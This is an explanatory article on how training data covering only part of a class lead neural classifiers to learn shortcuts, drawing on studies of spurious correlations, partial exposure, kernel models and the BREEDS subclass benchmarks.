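# How Training Data That Show Only Part of a Class Lead Neural Classifiers to Learn Shortcuts

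## How a classifier comes to use the wrong cue

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model gets the right answers on its training data using a property that nobody meant it to use. A model meant to recognise cows may respond to grass instead. It does well while the cows are on grass but fails when one is on a beach. Training data often allow this because they show only part of a category, such as cows in pastures but nowhere else.

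### What training measures

A neural classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers, often millions of them, called weights. Engineers collect photographs with their correct labels, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels, without anyone writing down what a cat looks like.

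To do this the procedure needs a measure of error. A loss function gives each example a number, close to zero if the network puts a high probability on the right label and large if it puts a high probability on a wrong one. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization, looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the training set:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

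Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for an input, $y_i$ for its label, $n$ for the number of examples and $\ell$ for the loss. The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small batch of examples, adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, and repeats.

A cue is any property of the input that a classifier can use to predict the label. The formula does not include the reason a label is correct, so two cues that lead to the same answers on all $n$ examples also lead to the same loss.

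A low training error is also weak evidence because the network may have memorised the training set without learning any general rule. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced every label in an image collection with a random one, so that no cue could predict the labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly with the same training settings, which they could only have done by memorising it. Engineers guard against this by holding back a random part of the data as a test set. Such a test is in-distribution, meaning that its data come from the same source as the training data. It exposes memorisation, because memorised labels do not help with new pictures, but it does not expose a cue that happens to work in both the training and test sets.

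### Two empty cells

Suppose that someone wants to tell cats from dogs and collects 1,000 photographs. All the cats are indoors and all the dogs are outdoors.

| | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 500 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 500 |

A classifier could learn to answer "cat" when the animal is shaped like a cat, or when the picture shows a room. Both rules give the same answers on all 1,000 photographs because every cat is indoors and every dog is outdoors. A random split into training and test pictures leaves both sets without outdoor cats or indoor dogs, and adding a thousand times as many pictures of the same two kinds would not fill that gap. Only pictures of cats outdoors or dogs indoors could distinguish the two rules.

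For an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, which they picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the image, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people would notice, and they used a simple statistical model on top of features from an existing network. The experiment therefore shows that this failure can happen, but provides little evidence about how often it does.

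Empty cells do not force the wrong rule on a network either. A recent case comes from robotics, where Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained robot controllers that take camera images and a written instruction. Each of two tasks came with its own camera viewpoint, and the test then swapped the viewpoints. Some controllers carried out the task that matched the viewpoint and disregarded the instruction. The small SmolVLA model never did this, but a variant of it with a different vision-language model inside did so heavily, after training on the same data. The dataset left the choice open, and the network's design and earlier training went some way towards settling it. (Why they so often settle it in favour of the easier cue, a tendency called simplicity bias, is a matter for later.)

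### The vocabulary of the table

In the cat and dog table, the animal's shape is a core feature, a cue that belongs to the intended concept and stays valid when conditions change. The background is a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not belong to the intended concept and fails when conditions change. The statistical link between background and label is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but not in general. Each cell is a group, made up of all the examples that share a label and a value of some other property. A counterexample is a picture whose shortcut feature points to the wrong label, such as a cat on a lawn, and the table contains none.

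A spurious correlation can have more than one source. Cats spend more time indoors than dogs, so part of the correlation between cats and indoor settings exists in the world. The rest arose because the collector happened to find no outdoor cats. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls these sources world-induced and sampling-induced. Its example of a purely sampling-induced correlation is a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of one class.

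A precise definition is harder to come by, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) complains that the field still lacks a unified one. One recent attempt is in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). Write $c$ for the core feature, $s$ for the spurious feature and $y$ for the value to predict. The definition requires that

$$s \not\perp y \mid c \ \text{ in training}, \qquad s \perp y \mid c \ \text{ in use}.$$

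Once the core feature is known, the spurious feature adds information about the label during training but not afterwards. This description does not cover the cat example. If an animal's shape determines the label with certainty, the background adds no information, even when two combinations of animal and background are missing from the training data. The condition for training then fails, but a network may still rely on the background.

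*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two situations that are both described as learning a shortcut. In the first, the shortcut feature improves prediction. The paper cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a classifier has to use the ink to get the best possible score on such data. In the second, the core feature would have been enough, but the data do not distinguish the good rule from the bad one because certain combinations of features never occur. The paper calls this underspecification, and the cat and dog table is an example. A cat classifier could stop using the background without losing accuracy on familiar pictures, whereas the skin classifier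 would probably lose some accuracy if it stopped using the ink.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

Real datasets seldom have completely empty cells. More often they contain a few counterexamples, and the usual summary figure can hide how the classifier handles them.

Take an invented test set in which 95% of the images follow the correlation (cats indoors, dogs outdoors) and 5% break it. Suppose that the classifier gets 98% right in each of the two common groups and 30% right in each of the two rare ones. Its average accuracy is

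$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.931 + 0.015 = 0.946,$$

or 94.6%. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 30%. A rule that went by the background alone, with no regard to the animal, would have an average of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. By the average it is the better classifier.

The average also depends on the mix of test images. If half of them broke the correlation, the same classifier would score 64%. This matters when comparing published results because some researchers test on an even mix and others on a skewed one.

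Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, ran a real version of the example. They trained classifiers on 1,700 photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors, and varied the share of counterexamples. The test set of 576 images was balanced. Ordinary training gave these results:

| Counterexamples in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 84.0% | 71.5% |
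| 6% | 82.3% | 70.1% |
| 1% | 75.9% | 56.2% |

Because the test was balanced, the average falls as well. Going from 12% to 6% counterexamples in training changes the result by only a few pictures, which may be noise. The change is much larger at 1%, which leaves 17 counterexamples in the whole training set.

Training error may not reveal a shortcut, even when it is broken down by group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. The network reached at least 99.9% training accuracy in every group, but on new pictures its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. They found the same pattern on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with artificial backgrounds.

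So the network had fitted the rare training pictures without learning a rule that covered new ones like them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that a network can easily overfit a handful of counterexamples, memorising them one by one, and keep using the shortcut for everything else. They add that the data held back for checking a model often share the training set's correlation. Those data then also contain very few counterexamples, so any estimate of worst-group accuracy from them is unreliable.

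### Where the name comes from

The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which argued that many known failures of neural networks were symptoms of one problem. Earlier work had used separate names for such cases, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. The paper's examples include the cow on the beach and a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on those from elsewhere. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases. In another example, a language model picked out the correct line of argument at better than chance by detecting the word "not".

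"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" classifies decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fit the training data. Some of those also work on new in-distribution examples, and some of these also work on out-of-distribution data, which differ from the training data in a relevant way. A shortcut is a rule that works on new in-distribution examples but fails on out-of-distribution data.

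"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a toy task in which a network must tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore classify the images by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A plain three-layer network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every place in the image, could not have taken this shortcut, so the design of the network mattered as well as the data.

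A drawback of this definition is that identifying a shortcut requires a suitable test and someone to say what the intended rule was, which Geirhos and colleagues concede is "in the eye of the beholder". If the purpose were to sort photographs by setting, the living room would be the core feature and the cat a distraction.

They also argued that shortcuts do not go away as datasets grow, and later evidence supports this. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, examined about 40 million captioned web images that included camera data. Pictures with captions about football, for example, tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. In a controlled experiment, they paired each class in a standard image collection with its own JPEG compression setting and varied how consistent the pairing was. The more consistent the pairing, the more the network's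 recognition of objects depended on compression traces that people can hardly see.

Older terms are still used alongside "shortcut". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a spurious correlation as a property of the data and a shortcut as a model's use of it. "Clever Hans behaviour" means the same as a shortcut and is named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces. Many machine-learning papers also call the shortcut feature a "confounder", but the survey recommends reserving that word for its meaning in causal analysis, a common cause of two things.

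### Two senses of "partial"

A classifier may fail on some cats because its training set shows only part of the class, or because the network learns only part of what the training set shows. These causes are easy to confuse because the result is the same.

A training set has partial coverage when it contains only some kinds of member of a class, or only some combinations of the class's properties. The missing outdoor cats are an example of a missing combination, while a collection with no hairless cats is missing a kind. *Change is Hard* (2023), a study of how groups shift between training and use, also distinguishes a property that goes with the wrong label in training from one that is absent from training.

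Partial feature learning is a property of the trained network, which uses only some of the features in its training data that could identify a class. If each of the table's four cells held 250 pictures, the background would not predict the class, but the network might still recognise cats by their fur and ignore their outline. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, which standard networks label an elephant. Texture is a real attribute of animals, unlike a living room, so the network is using a relevant feature but missing others. Photographs of cats on lawns would fill an empty cell in the table, but they would not guarantee that a network uses all the relevant features they contain.

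## What a classifier does with combinations it never saw

In the cat and dog table, outdoor cats and indoor dogs were both missing. Suppose that the collector now adds pictures of indoor dogs. A classifier that relies on the background gets these pictures wrong, so the animal's shape is the only single cue that fits all the training data. Even so, networks often misclassify a group that is still missing, as the outdoor cats are here. In tests on film reviews and faces, networks did better on the missing group after training on less varied data.

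*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) introduces a protocol that measures this effect. Its design comes from psychology experiments on how people learn categories.

### Three training sets and one missing combination

Each object in the protocol has two properties, each with two possible values. One, the discriminant, decides the label and is therefore a core feature. The other, the distractor, does not affect the label, but it can become a shortcut feature if the training data happen to link it to the label. In the paper's illustration, each object is green or purple and is a diamond or a circle. Green objects are labelled "dax" and purple ones "fep", both made-up names, so colour is the discriminant and shape is the distractor. The test object is always a green circle, which none of the three training sets contains.

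In the cue conflict condition, the training set contains green diamonds and purple circles, so colour and shape predict the label equally well, as animal and background did in the original cat and dog table. In the zero shot condition, the training set contains green diamonds and purple diamonds. Shape never varies, so it cannot predict the label, but the learner must classify circles at test time without having seen any in training. The partial exposure condition adds purple circles to the zero shot set, making it like a collection that lacks only the outdoor cats.

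The conditions separate two ways of generalizing. A rule-based learner uses the fewest features that account for the labels. An exemplar-based learner compares a new object with the training examples (the exemplars) on all their features, and gives it the label of those it most resembles. If neither learner finds colour easier than shape, they should treat the green circle as follows:

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner | Exemplar-based learner |
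|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | either label | either label |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | either label |

Only partial exposure distinguishes a rule-based learner from an exemplar-based one. Diamonds now come with both labels, so a rule-based learner rules out shape and classifies by colour, as people typically do. An exemplar-based learner remains as undecided as in cue conflict, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep, and the purple diamond has neither feature in common with it.

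### The measures

To apply this to any dataset, Dasgupta and colleagues describe the training set with two numbers. $\pi_0$ is the share of class 0 (the feps) that has the distractor (being a circle), and $\pi_1$ is the same share for class 1 (the daxes). In every condition, the two classes are equally large and the total number of examples is the same. Because the training set has no green circles, $\pi_1$ is always 0, while $\pi_0$ is 1 in cue conflict, 0 in zero shot and 0.5 in partial exposure.

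Let $A_{CC}$, $A_{ZS}$ and $A_{PE}$ be the expected accuracy on the missing combination after training in each condition. The first measure is feature-level bias, which captures whether a learner finds one property easier than the other:

$$\text{FLB} = A_{CC} - 0.5$$

It is negative if the learner prefers the distractor and positive if it prefers the discriminant. The other measure is exemplar-versus-rule propensity:

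$$\text{EvR} = A_{ZS} - A_{PE}$$

A purely rule-based learner scores zero because the extra group does not change its answer. The zero-shot result is a baseline that shows whether the learner has learned the discriminant and can apply it to an unfamiliar value of the distractor.

Partial exposure also creates a spurious correlation, since every circle in the training set is a fep. Its strength is

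$$\rho = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\pi_0 - \pi_1}{2}, \quad \beta = \frac{\pi_0 + \pi_1}{2}.$$

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two properties, with the sign turned round so that a distractor concentrated in class 0 gives a positive number. For partial exposure, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.25, so

$$\rho = \frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}} = \frac{0.25}{0.433} \approx 0.58.$$

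In cue conflict, $\rho$ is 1. In zero shot, $\rho$ is undefined, because one property never varies and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Under partial exposure, a classifier that used shape alone, calling every circle a fep and every diamond a dax, would get 75% of the training examples right.

Dasgupta and colleagues first tested EvR on learners whose behaviour they knew in advance, using points on a plane instead of objects. A linear classifier, which can draw only a straight boundary, scored zero. A Gaussian process, which labels a point by its similarity to the training points, scored high, and a small neural network fell between them. Giving the linear classifier the product of the two features as an extra input raised its EvR, and adding a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero lowered it again. EvR therefore seems to track what it should, at least where both features are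 equally easy to learn.

### Film reviews and blond men

The film-review test used a standard collection of reviews labelled with positive or negative sentiment. Dasgupta and colleagues chose the word "film" as a distractor because it occurs in roughly half the texts and is equally common in both classes. They trained a small recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, and tested it on reviews that contained "film" and all had the same sentiment.

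| Condition | Accuracy on the missing combination |
|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 19.7% |
| Zero shot | 84% |
| Partial exposure | 30.1% |

The cue conflict figure gives a feature-level bias of −0.30, so detecting one word was much easier for the network than working out the sentiment. The network could still learn sentiment, since it got 84% right when the training data didn't contain "film". Adding "film" reviews of the other sentiment lowered its accuracy by 54 percentage points.

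Exemplar-based generalization is unlikely to explain the whole drop. An exemplar-based learner with no preference between the features would be right about half the time, well above the 30.1% observed. The network must also have favored the easy distractor, which often led it to the wrong label. A test with several pairs of features, some of them equally easy to learn, is therefore useful.

Dasgupta and colleagues used CelebA for that test, the collection of celebrity photographs in which Sagawa and colleagues had found few blond men. They trained residual networks, a common design for image recognition, on six pairs of attributes such as "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick". EvR was not clearly negative for any pair. It varied with feature-level bias, but the line they fitted through the results still gave a positive EvR at zero feature-level bias. This suggests that ease of learning does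 not explain all of the EvR, though six pairs are not many for fitting a line.

They then left blond men out of the training data and used "male" and "blond" in turn as the label. The partial exposure set contained non-blond men, non-blond women and blond women. To turn it into a zero shot set, they discarded the blond women when the label was "male" and the non-blond men when it was "blond".

| Label | Group discarded | Accuracy on blond men, all three groups | Accuracy on blond men, after discarding |
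|---|---|---|---|
| Male | blond women | 60.2% (± 7.3) | 75.1% (± 3.1) |
| Blond | non-blond men | 49.8% (± 3.8) | 68.2% (± 3.3) |

The differences of 15 and 18 points are larger than the uncertainty. But the protocol keeps the total number of pictures constant, so the networks in the last column trained on more pictures of the two remaining groups, whereas simply deleting a group would leave a smaller dataset. The figures also cover only blond men, and a network may well do worse on blond women if it never trained on any.

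### Why less data gave a better result

The discarded pictures of blond women were consistent with the intended rule. A network that had learned to recognise men from non-blond faces could have labelled most blond women correctly too, so adding them did not require a different decision boundary. But adding them made hair colour useful as a second cue. Without blond women, every training face is non-blond, so hair colour cannot lower the loss. Once they are included, blond hair always means "not male", and a network can reduce its loss by giving hair colour some weight. At test time, that weight pushes the network towards labelling blond men "not male".

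Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, calculated the size of this effect for a kernel model, a simpler learner that mathematicians often use as a stand-in for a neural network. A kernel model scores a new input by adding up its similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a weight. Training sets the weights so that the model scores the training examples correctly.

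For the coloured shapes, dax counts as +1 and fep as −1. Identical objects have similarity 1, objects that share one property have similarity $S$, and objects that share nothing have similarity 0. At $S = 0.5$, the model treats an object as the sum of its colour and its shape. As $S$ falls below 0.5, the model increasingly treats each combination as a separate item.

In zero shot, the two training objects share their shape. The weights that give scores of exactly +1 and −1 are $1/(1-S)$ for the green diamond and $-1/(1-S)$ for the purple one. The green circle resembles only the green diamond, so its score is

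$$m_{ZS} = \frac{S}{1-S}.$$

In partial exposure the green circle resembles two training objects, the green diamond by colour and the purple circle by shape. Solving for the three weights gives

$$m_{PE} = \frac{2S^2}{1-2S^2}.$$

With $S = 0.4$, the green diamond has a weight of 1.59, the purple diamond −1.47 and the purple circle −0.41. The green circle scores $0.4 \times (1.59 - 0.41) = 0.47$, compared with 0.67 in zero shot. With $S = 0.2$, it scores 0.09 with partial exposure and 0.25 in zero shot. The partial exposure score is lower for every $S$ between 0 and 0.5 because the purple circle's negative weight lowers the score of any circle.

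Lippl and Stachenfeld distinguish two faults. The first, which they call a memorization leak, lowers the score in both conditions because the model relies partly on whole combinations, which don't help it classify new ones. The second, a shortcut bias, lowers the score further in partial exposure because the model relies partly on shape and memorises the cases where shape predicts the wrong class.

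Both scores are positive, so this idealised model always labels the green circle correctly, but by a smaller margin. Real pictures vary, and this variation is more likely to change the label when the score is close to zero. The model also treats both properties alike, so it can account for a positive EvR between equally easy features, but not for an accuracy of 30.1% on film reviews, where the distractor was easier.

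Trained image networks broadly followed the theory. Lippl and Stachenfeld gave them a task in which a context cue decides which of two other features matters. When so many combinations were missing that the context alone predicted the label for two thirds of the training data, the networks scored below chance on the missing combinations. They scored above chance when fewer combinations were missing, which made the context less predictive. In a related addition task, the theory did not predict the exact sizes of the errors. The networks changed their internal features during training in that task, whereas the kernel model's features stay fixed.

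### Equal correlation, different behaviour

Dasgupta and colleagues showed that EvR measures more than sensitivity to the correlation of 0.58 by training classifiers on other data sets with the same $\rho$. One set had $\pi_0 = 0.825$ and $\pi_1 = 0.25$, which gives $\alpha = 0.2875$, $\beta = 0.5375$ and again $\rho = 0.58$. Face classifiers trained on such data did almost as well on the test combination as after zero shot training, so the large gap that partial exposure had produced nearly vanished.

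A single correlation figure does not determine the mixture of groups in a dataset. When class sizes are fixed, the proportions of the four groups depend on two numbers, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, which $\rho$ combines into one. Many mixtures therefore share the same value of $\rho$, and some contain a group that others lack entirely.

The experiment is weaker evidence that EvR measures a separate tendency. With $\pi_1 = 0.25$, a quarter of class 1 has the distractor, which means that one training example in eight belongs to the combination used for the test. The combination is no longer new. Nor could the experiment have avoided this, because with $\pi_1 = 0$ the formula reduces to

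$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\pi_0}{2 - \pi_0}},$$

and only $\pi_0 = 0.5$ gives 0.58. Any other training set with the same correlation has to include some of the missing group. The improvement may then simply come from having examples of it.

To repair a dataset with partial exposure, a collector can lower $\rho$ from 0.58 to 0.44 by removing some purple circles ($\pi_0 = 0.32$) or by adding a few green ones ($\pi_1 = 0.1$). For points in a plane, Dasgupta and colleagues found that adding members of the missing group led to more rule-based behaviour than removing examples. For faces, they found no clear difference between the two methods.

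### Larger grids

Other experiments seem to support the opposite approach, collecting as many combinations as possible. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to name two properties of an image, such as the colour and the identity of a digit. Each property had $n$ values, and each value appeared in training with exactly $k$ values of the other. With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, accuracy was close to 100% on familiar combinations, but digit recognition fell by about 78% on new ones. With $k = 1$, accuracy still fell by 60–80% when the networks were trained on four times as many images of the same combinations. When training covered more than three quarters of all combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most datasets. These results are somewhat optimistic, since Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to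 choose the best version of each network.

Image generators show a similar pattern. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), with dataset size fixed, training on more distinct combinations raised accuracy on unseen ones, while more images per combination did not. When the training set covered 75% of the colour and shape combinations, the generator got both colour and shape right on every missing combination.

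These results are consistent with those on blond men, because added combinations help when they break links between properties, but an uneven addition can create a link. In the grids of Uselis and colleagues, every value is paired with the same number of others. If each shape appears with $k$ colours equally often, shape alone predicts colour with a success rate of $1/k$, so each additional colour makes the shortcut less useful. Partial exposure adds one group without its counterpart. Circles enter the training set with only one label, so a property that had predicted nothing becomes predictive.

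Something similar happens when engineers merge whole datasets. *When More is Less* (2023) added data from a second site to a training set and tested on data from that same site, where the addition should have helped. Worst-group accuracy still fell in 43% of cases. The paper attributes this to spurious correlations that the merger introduced.

Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that, however varied its training, a kernel model given an unseen pair of properties can only add a value for one property to a value for the other. This is enough for daxes and feps, but it cannot work if the label depends on the pairing itself, as with exclusive or (XOR), where the answer is yes if exactly one of two conditions holds.

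Neural networks do not always share this limit. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained a small network on a grid of cells that change according to an XOR rule, withheld direct supervision on one entry of the rule, and designed the task so that judging by similarity would fail. The network still recovered the entry with up to 100% accuracy, and the researchers extracted an exact XOR computation from its weights.

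### Learning from weights and from context

That network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer can learn a task through training, which changes its weights, or from labelled examples placed in its input, known as the context, which leave the weights unchanged. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial exposure test on both kinds of learning in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*.

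Each stimulus consisted of two strings of numbers, one per property, so that neither property was easier than the other. Small transformers that learned the three combinations through training labelled the missing one entirely by the rule. When the combinations appeared only in the context, the transformers chose each of the two candidate labels equally often, as an exemplar-based learner should. The examples also included a third label, which showed that the transformers were not simply guessing. Further training on sequences that called for the rule made them follow it in context as well.

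The transformers generalized by rules from information stored in their weights, but the residual networks trained on faces, which also learned through their weights, had a positive EvR. The difference may come from the architecture or from the cleanly separated properties in the transformer experiment. Chan and colleagues did not test transformers on photographs, so their experiment does not show which.

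They also tested language models already trained on large amounts of text, using words for shapes and colours and nonsense words as labels. A model with 70 billion weights tended to follow the rule when it learned from context, while one with a billion weights behaved almost exactly like an exemplar-based learner. They suggest that language contains many sparse rules and that only larger models learn this structure. Making the small transformers bigger had no such effect, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

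Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave a large language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, invented facts either through additional training or in its context. After training on sentences that gave a fictional celebrity's name before the description, the model scored close to zero when it had to go from description to name. With the same sentences in its context, it scored close to the maximum. The model thus used facts more flexibly from context than from training, the reverse of what one might have guessed from the earlier results with small transformers. However, reversing a fact is a different skill from ignoring a distractor, and context helped very little with inferring a category's other properties when the training set gave only the larger category it belonged to.

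People and transformers may differ less than the contrast between rules and exemplars suggests. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave 530 people and a set of transformers the same rule-learning task. They varied how diverse and repetitive the examples were, and measured how well each learner applied the rule to new cases and recalled old ones. Both groups responded to these changes in very similar ways.

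### When resemblance is the better guide

Rule-based generalization is the right choice for blond men, because hair colour has no bearing on the label and the user wants comparable accuracy in every group. It would be a poor choice for a category with many rare and irregular members. A hairless cat may not fit the simple rule that covers other cats, and a classifier trained on a few pictures of hairless cats does better by comparing new images with those pictures. Dasgupta and colleagues make this point about datasets with a long tail of rare cases, where a single rule overgeneralizes. Chan and colleagues add that comparing all features is useful when there is too little data to show which feature matters.

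Many tasks require a learner both to apply a rule to new combinations and to remember exceptions. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) studied a learner that must infer a ranking from pairs such as A > B and B > C while also remembering one pair that violates the ranking. A kernel model that only adds up values for the separate items learns the ranking but cannot store the exception. Treating every pair as unique lets a model store the exception, but it then cannot rank new pairs. Models between these extremes can do both, though their success is sensitive to how they represent the items. Language models that Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned on such rankings generally followed the rule but made the kinds of systematic mistakes the theory predicts.

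Language models can also prefer rules more strongly than people do. In the number game, a player receives a few numbers from an unknown set and judges which others belong. Given 60, the player might think of multiples of ten or of numbers near 60. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that people switch between these two kinds of concept, whereas language models rely more on mathematical rules and need more examples before they generalize.

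### What makes a network exemplar-based

Dasgupta and colleagues could not conclusively determine what in a model produces either bias. Wider networks had a higher EvR on the points in a plane, which suggested that spare capacity encourages exemplar-based behaviour. But networks of three depths and six widths showed no consistent difference on faces. The researchers suspect that any network able to learn facial attributes already has more than enough capacity for the effect to appear.

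Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory partly explains how a classifier treats combinations it never saw. In their model, this depends on how strongly the network's internal features represent whole combinations relative to single properties. In networks with random weights, that balance depends on depth and on the function each unit applies to its input. Very deep networks of one common type represent only whole combinations, and so become lookup tables. However, training can change these features.

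Architecture can also help. Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 image models and concluded that general-purpose designs lack the inductive biases needed to handle new combinations. Their alternative, Attribute Invariant Networks, improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines with 16% more parameters, compared with 600% more for a design that keeps the properties fully separate.

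## Training on some subclasses or viewpoints and testing on others

Some training sets lack whole subclasses, like the cat collection with no hairless cats. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) introduced a set of tests that use subclasses missing from the training data. Typical image classifiers labeled around 90% of pictures correctly when the subclasses were familiar, but only about 40–60% when they were new subclasses of the same classes. People did almost as well on the new subclasses as on the familiar ones.

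### Splitting a superclass

The tests use ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 narrow classes such as "trench coat" and "Siamese cat". Santurkar and colleagues grouped these classes into superclasses, such as "garment" and "mammal", and labeled each photograph only with its superclass. They then randomly split the subclasses of each superclass into two halves, trained networks on one half and tested them on the other.

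ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". Coverings can't be recognised as a group by sight, so Santurkar and colleagues removed such categories and regrouped the classes by appearance, partly by hand.

In the task with the broadest categories, the training pictures of garments show trench coats, gowns, ponchos, jerseys, bikinis and five other kinds. The test pictures show lab coats, pajamas, cardigans, aprons, sweatshirts and five others. A residual network with 50 layers, ResNet-50, gave these results on the four tasks:

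| Task | Superclasses | Training subclasses in each | Accuracy, familiar subclasses | Accuracy, new subclasses | New subclasses, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 10 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 4 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 17 | 2 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 2 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

The garment example comes from Entity-13. Santurkar and colleagues trained six network architectures, from the early AlexNet to the later DenseNet-121, and accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. Networks that did better on familiar subclasses also tended to keep a larger share of their accuracy on new ones. The table's rows are hard to compare because the tasks differ in number of classes, amount of training data and how similar the subclasses are.

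For the human comparison, each annotator saw 20 pictures from each of two superclasses, without their names, and sorted 12 new pictures into the two groups. Without the names, annotators couldn't rely on knowing that a lab coat is a garment. Their accuracy fell only slightly on new subclasses, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. On the same kind of two-way choice, DenseNet-121 was more accurate than the annotators on familiar subclasses and less accurate on new ones. The annotators had seen lab coats before, so they and the network did not have equal training, but their results do show that the pictures contain enough information to do the task.

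### Unfamiliar appearance or a shortcut

A network might fail to recognise a lab coat as a garment either because lab coats look too unlike the garments in its training set or because it relied on a shortcut, such as the setting. If its training garments mostly appeared in streets and on beaches, a laboratory background could count as evidence against the label "garment", and the network would then also misclassify a trench coat in a laboratory.

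To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to keep the object familiar, change only the suspected cue, and check whether the wrong answers change with it. BREEDS cannot do this because a new subclass changes both the object's appearance and its surroundings. The robot experiments described below isolate the cue, and an experiment that pastes objects into photographs comes close to doing so.

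In BREEDS, accuracy on new subclasses was much higher when Santurkar and colleagues put closely related subclasses on both sides of the split than when they kept them together on one side. This suggests that the errors come from unfamiliar appearance, though related subclasses probably share surroundings too. Some errors may also come from the categories themselves. In Entity-13, for example, models are trained on bibs as "accessories" and tested on aprons as "garments".

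The last column of the table is harder to interpret. Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the trained network's last layer, which turns internal features into a label, on pictures of the new subclasses. This recovered 58% of the lost accuracy on Entity-13 and 81% on Living-17. The earlier layers must therefore have extracted many features useful for the new subclasses, and the original last layer gave them the wrong weights. A shortcut would have this effect, but so would a training set that didn't show how much those features should count for a lab coat.

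The training method also affects the size of the drop. An ordinary classifier learns only what separates the classes, whereas a generative classifier models what whole images of each class look like and picks the class under which a new image is most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested generative classifiers on Living-17 and Entity-30. At equal accuracy on familiar subclasses, they did better than ordinary classifiers on new ones, and the advantage was much larger on Entity-30. So some of the drop caused by unfamiliar appearance can probably be avoided. However, the paper compared them with the networks from 2020, not with the best ordinary classifiers available in 2025.

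*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) enlarges this design to 25 categories, with 383 training subclasses and 3,872 new ones, to study whether a network's confidence remains reliable when its accuracy falls.

### Car models and viewpoints

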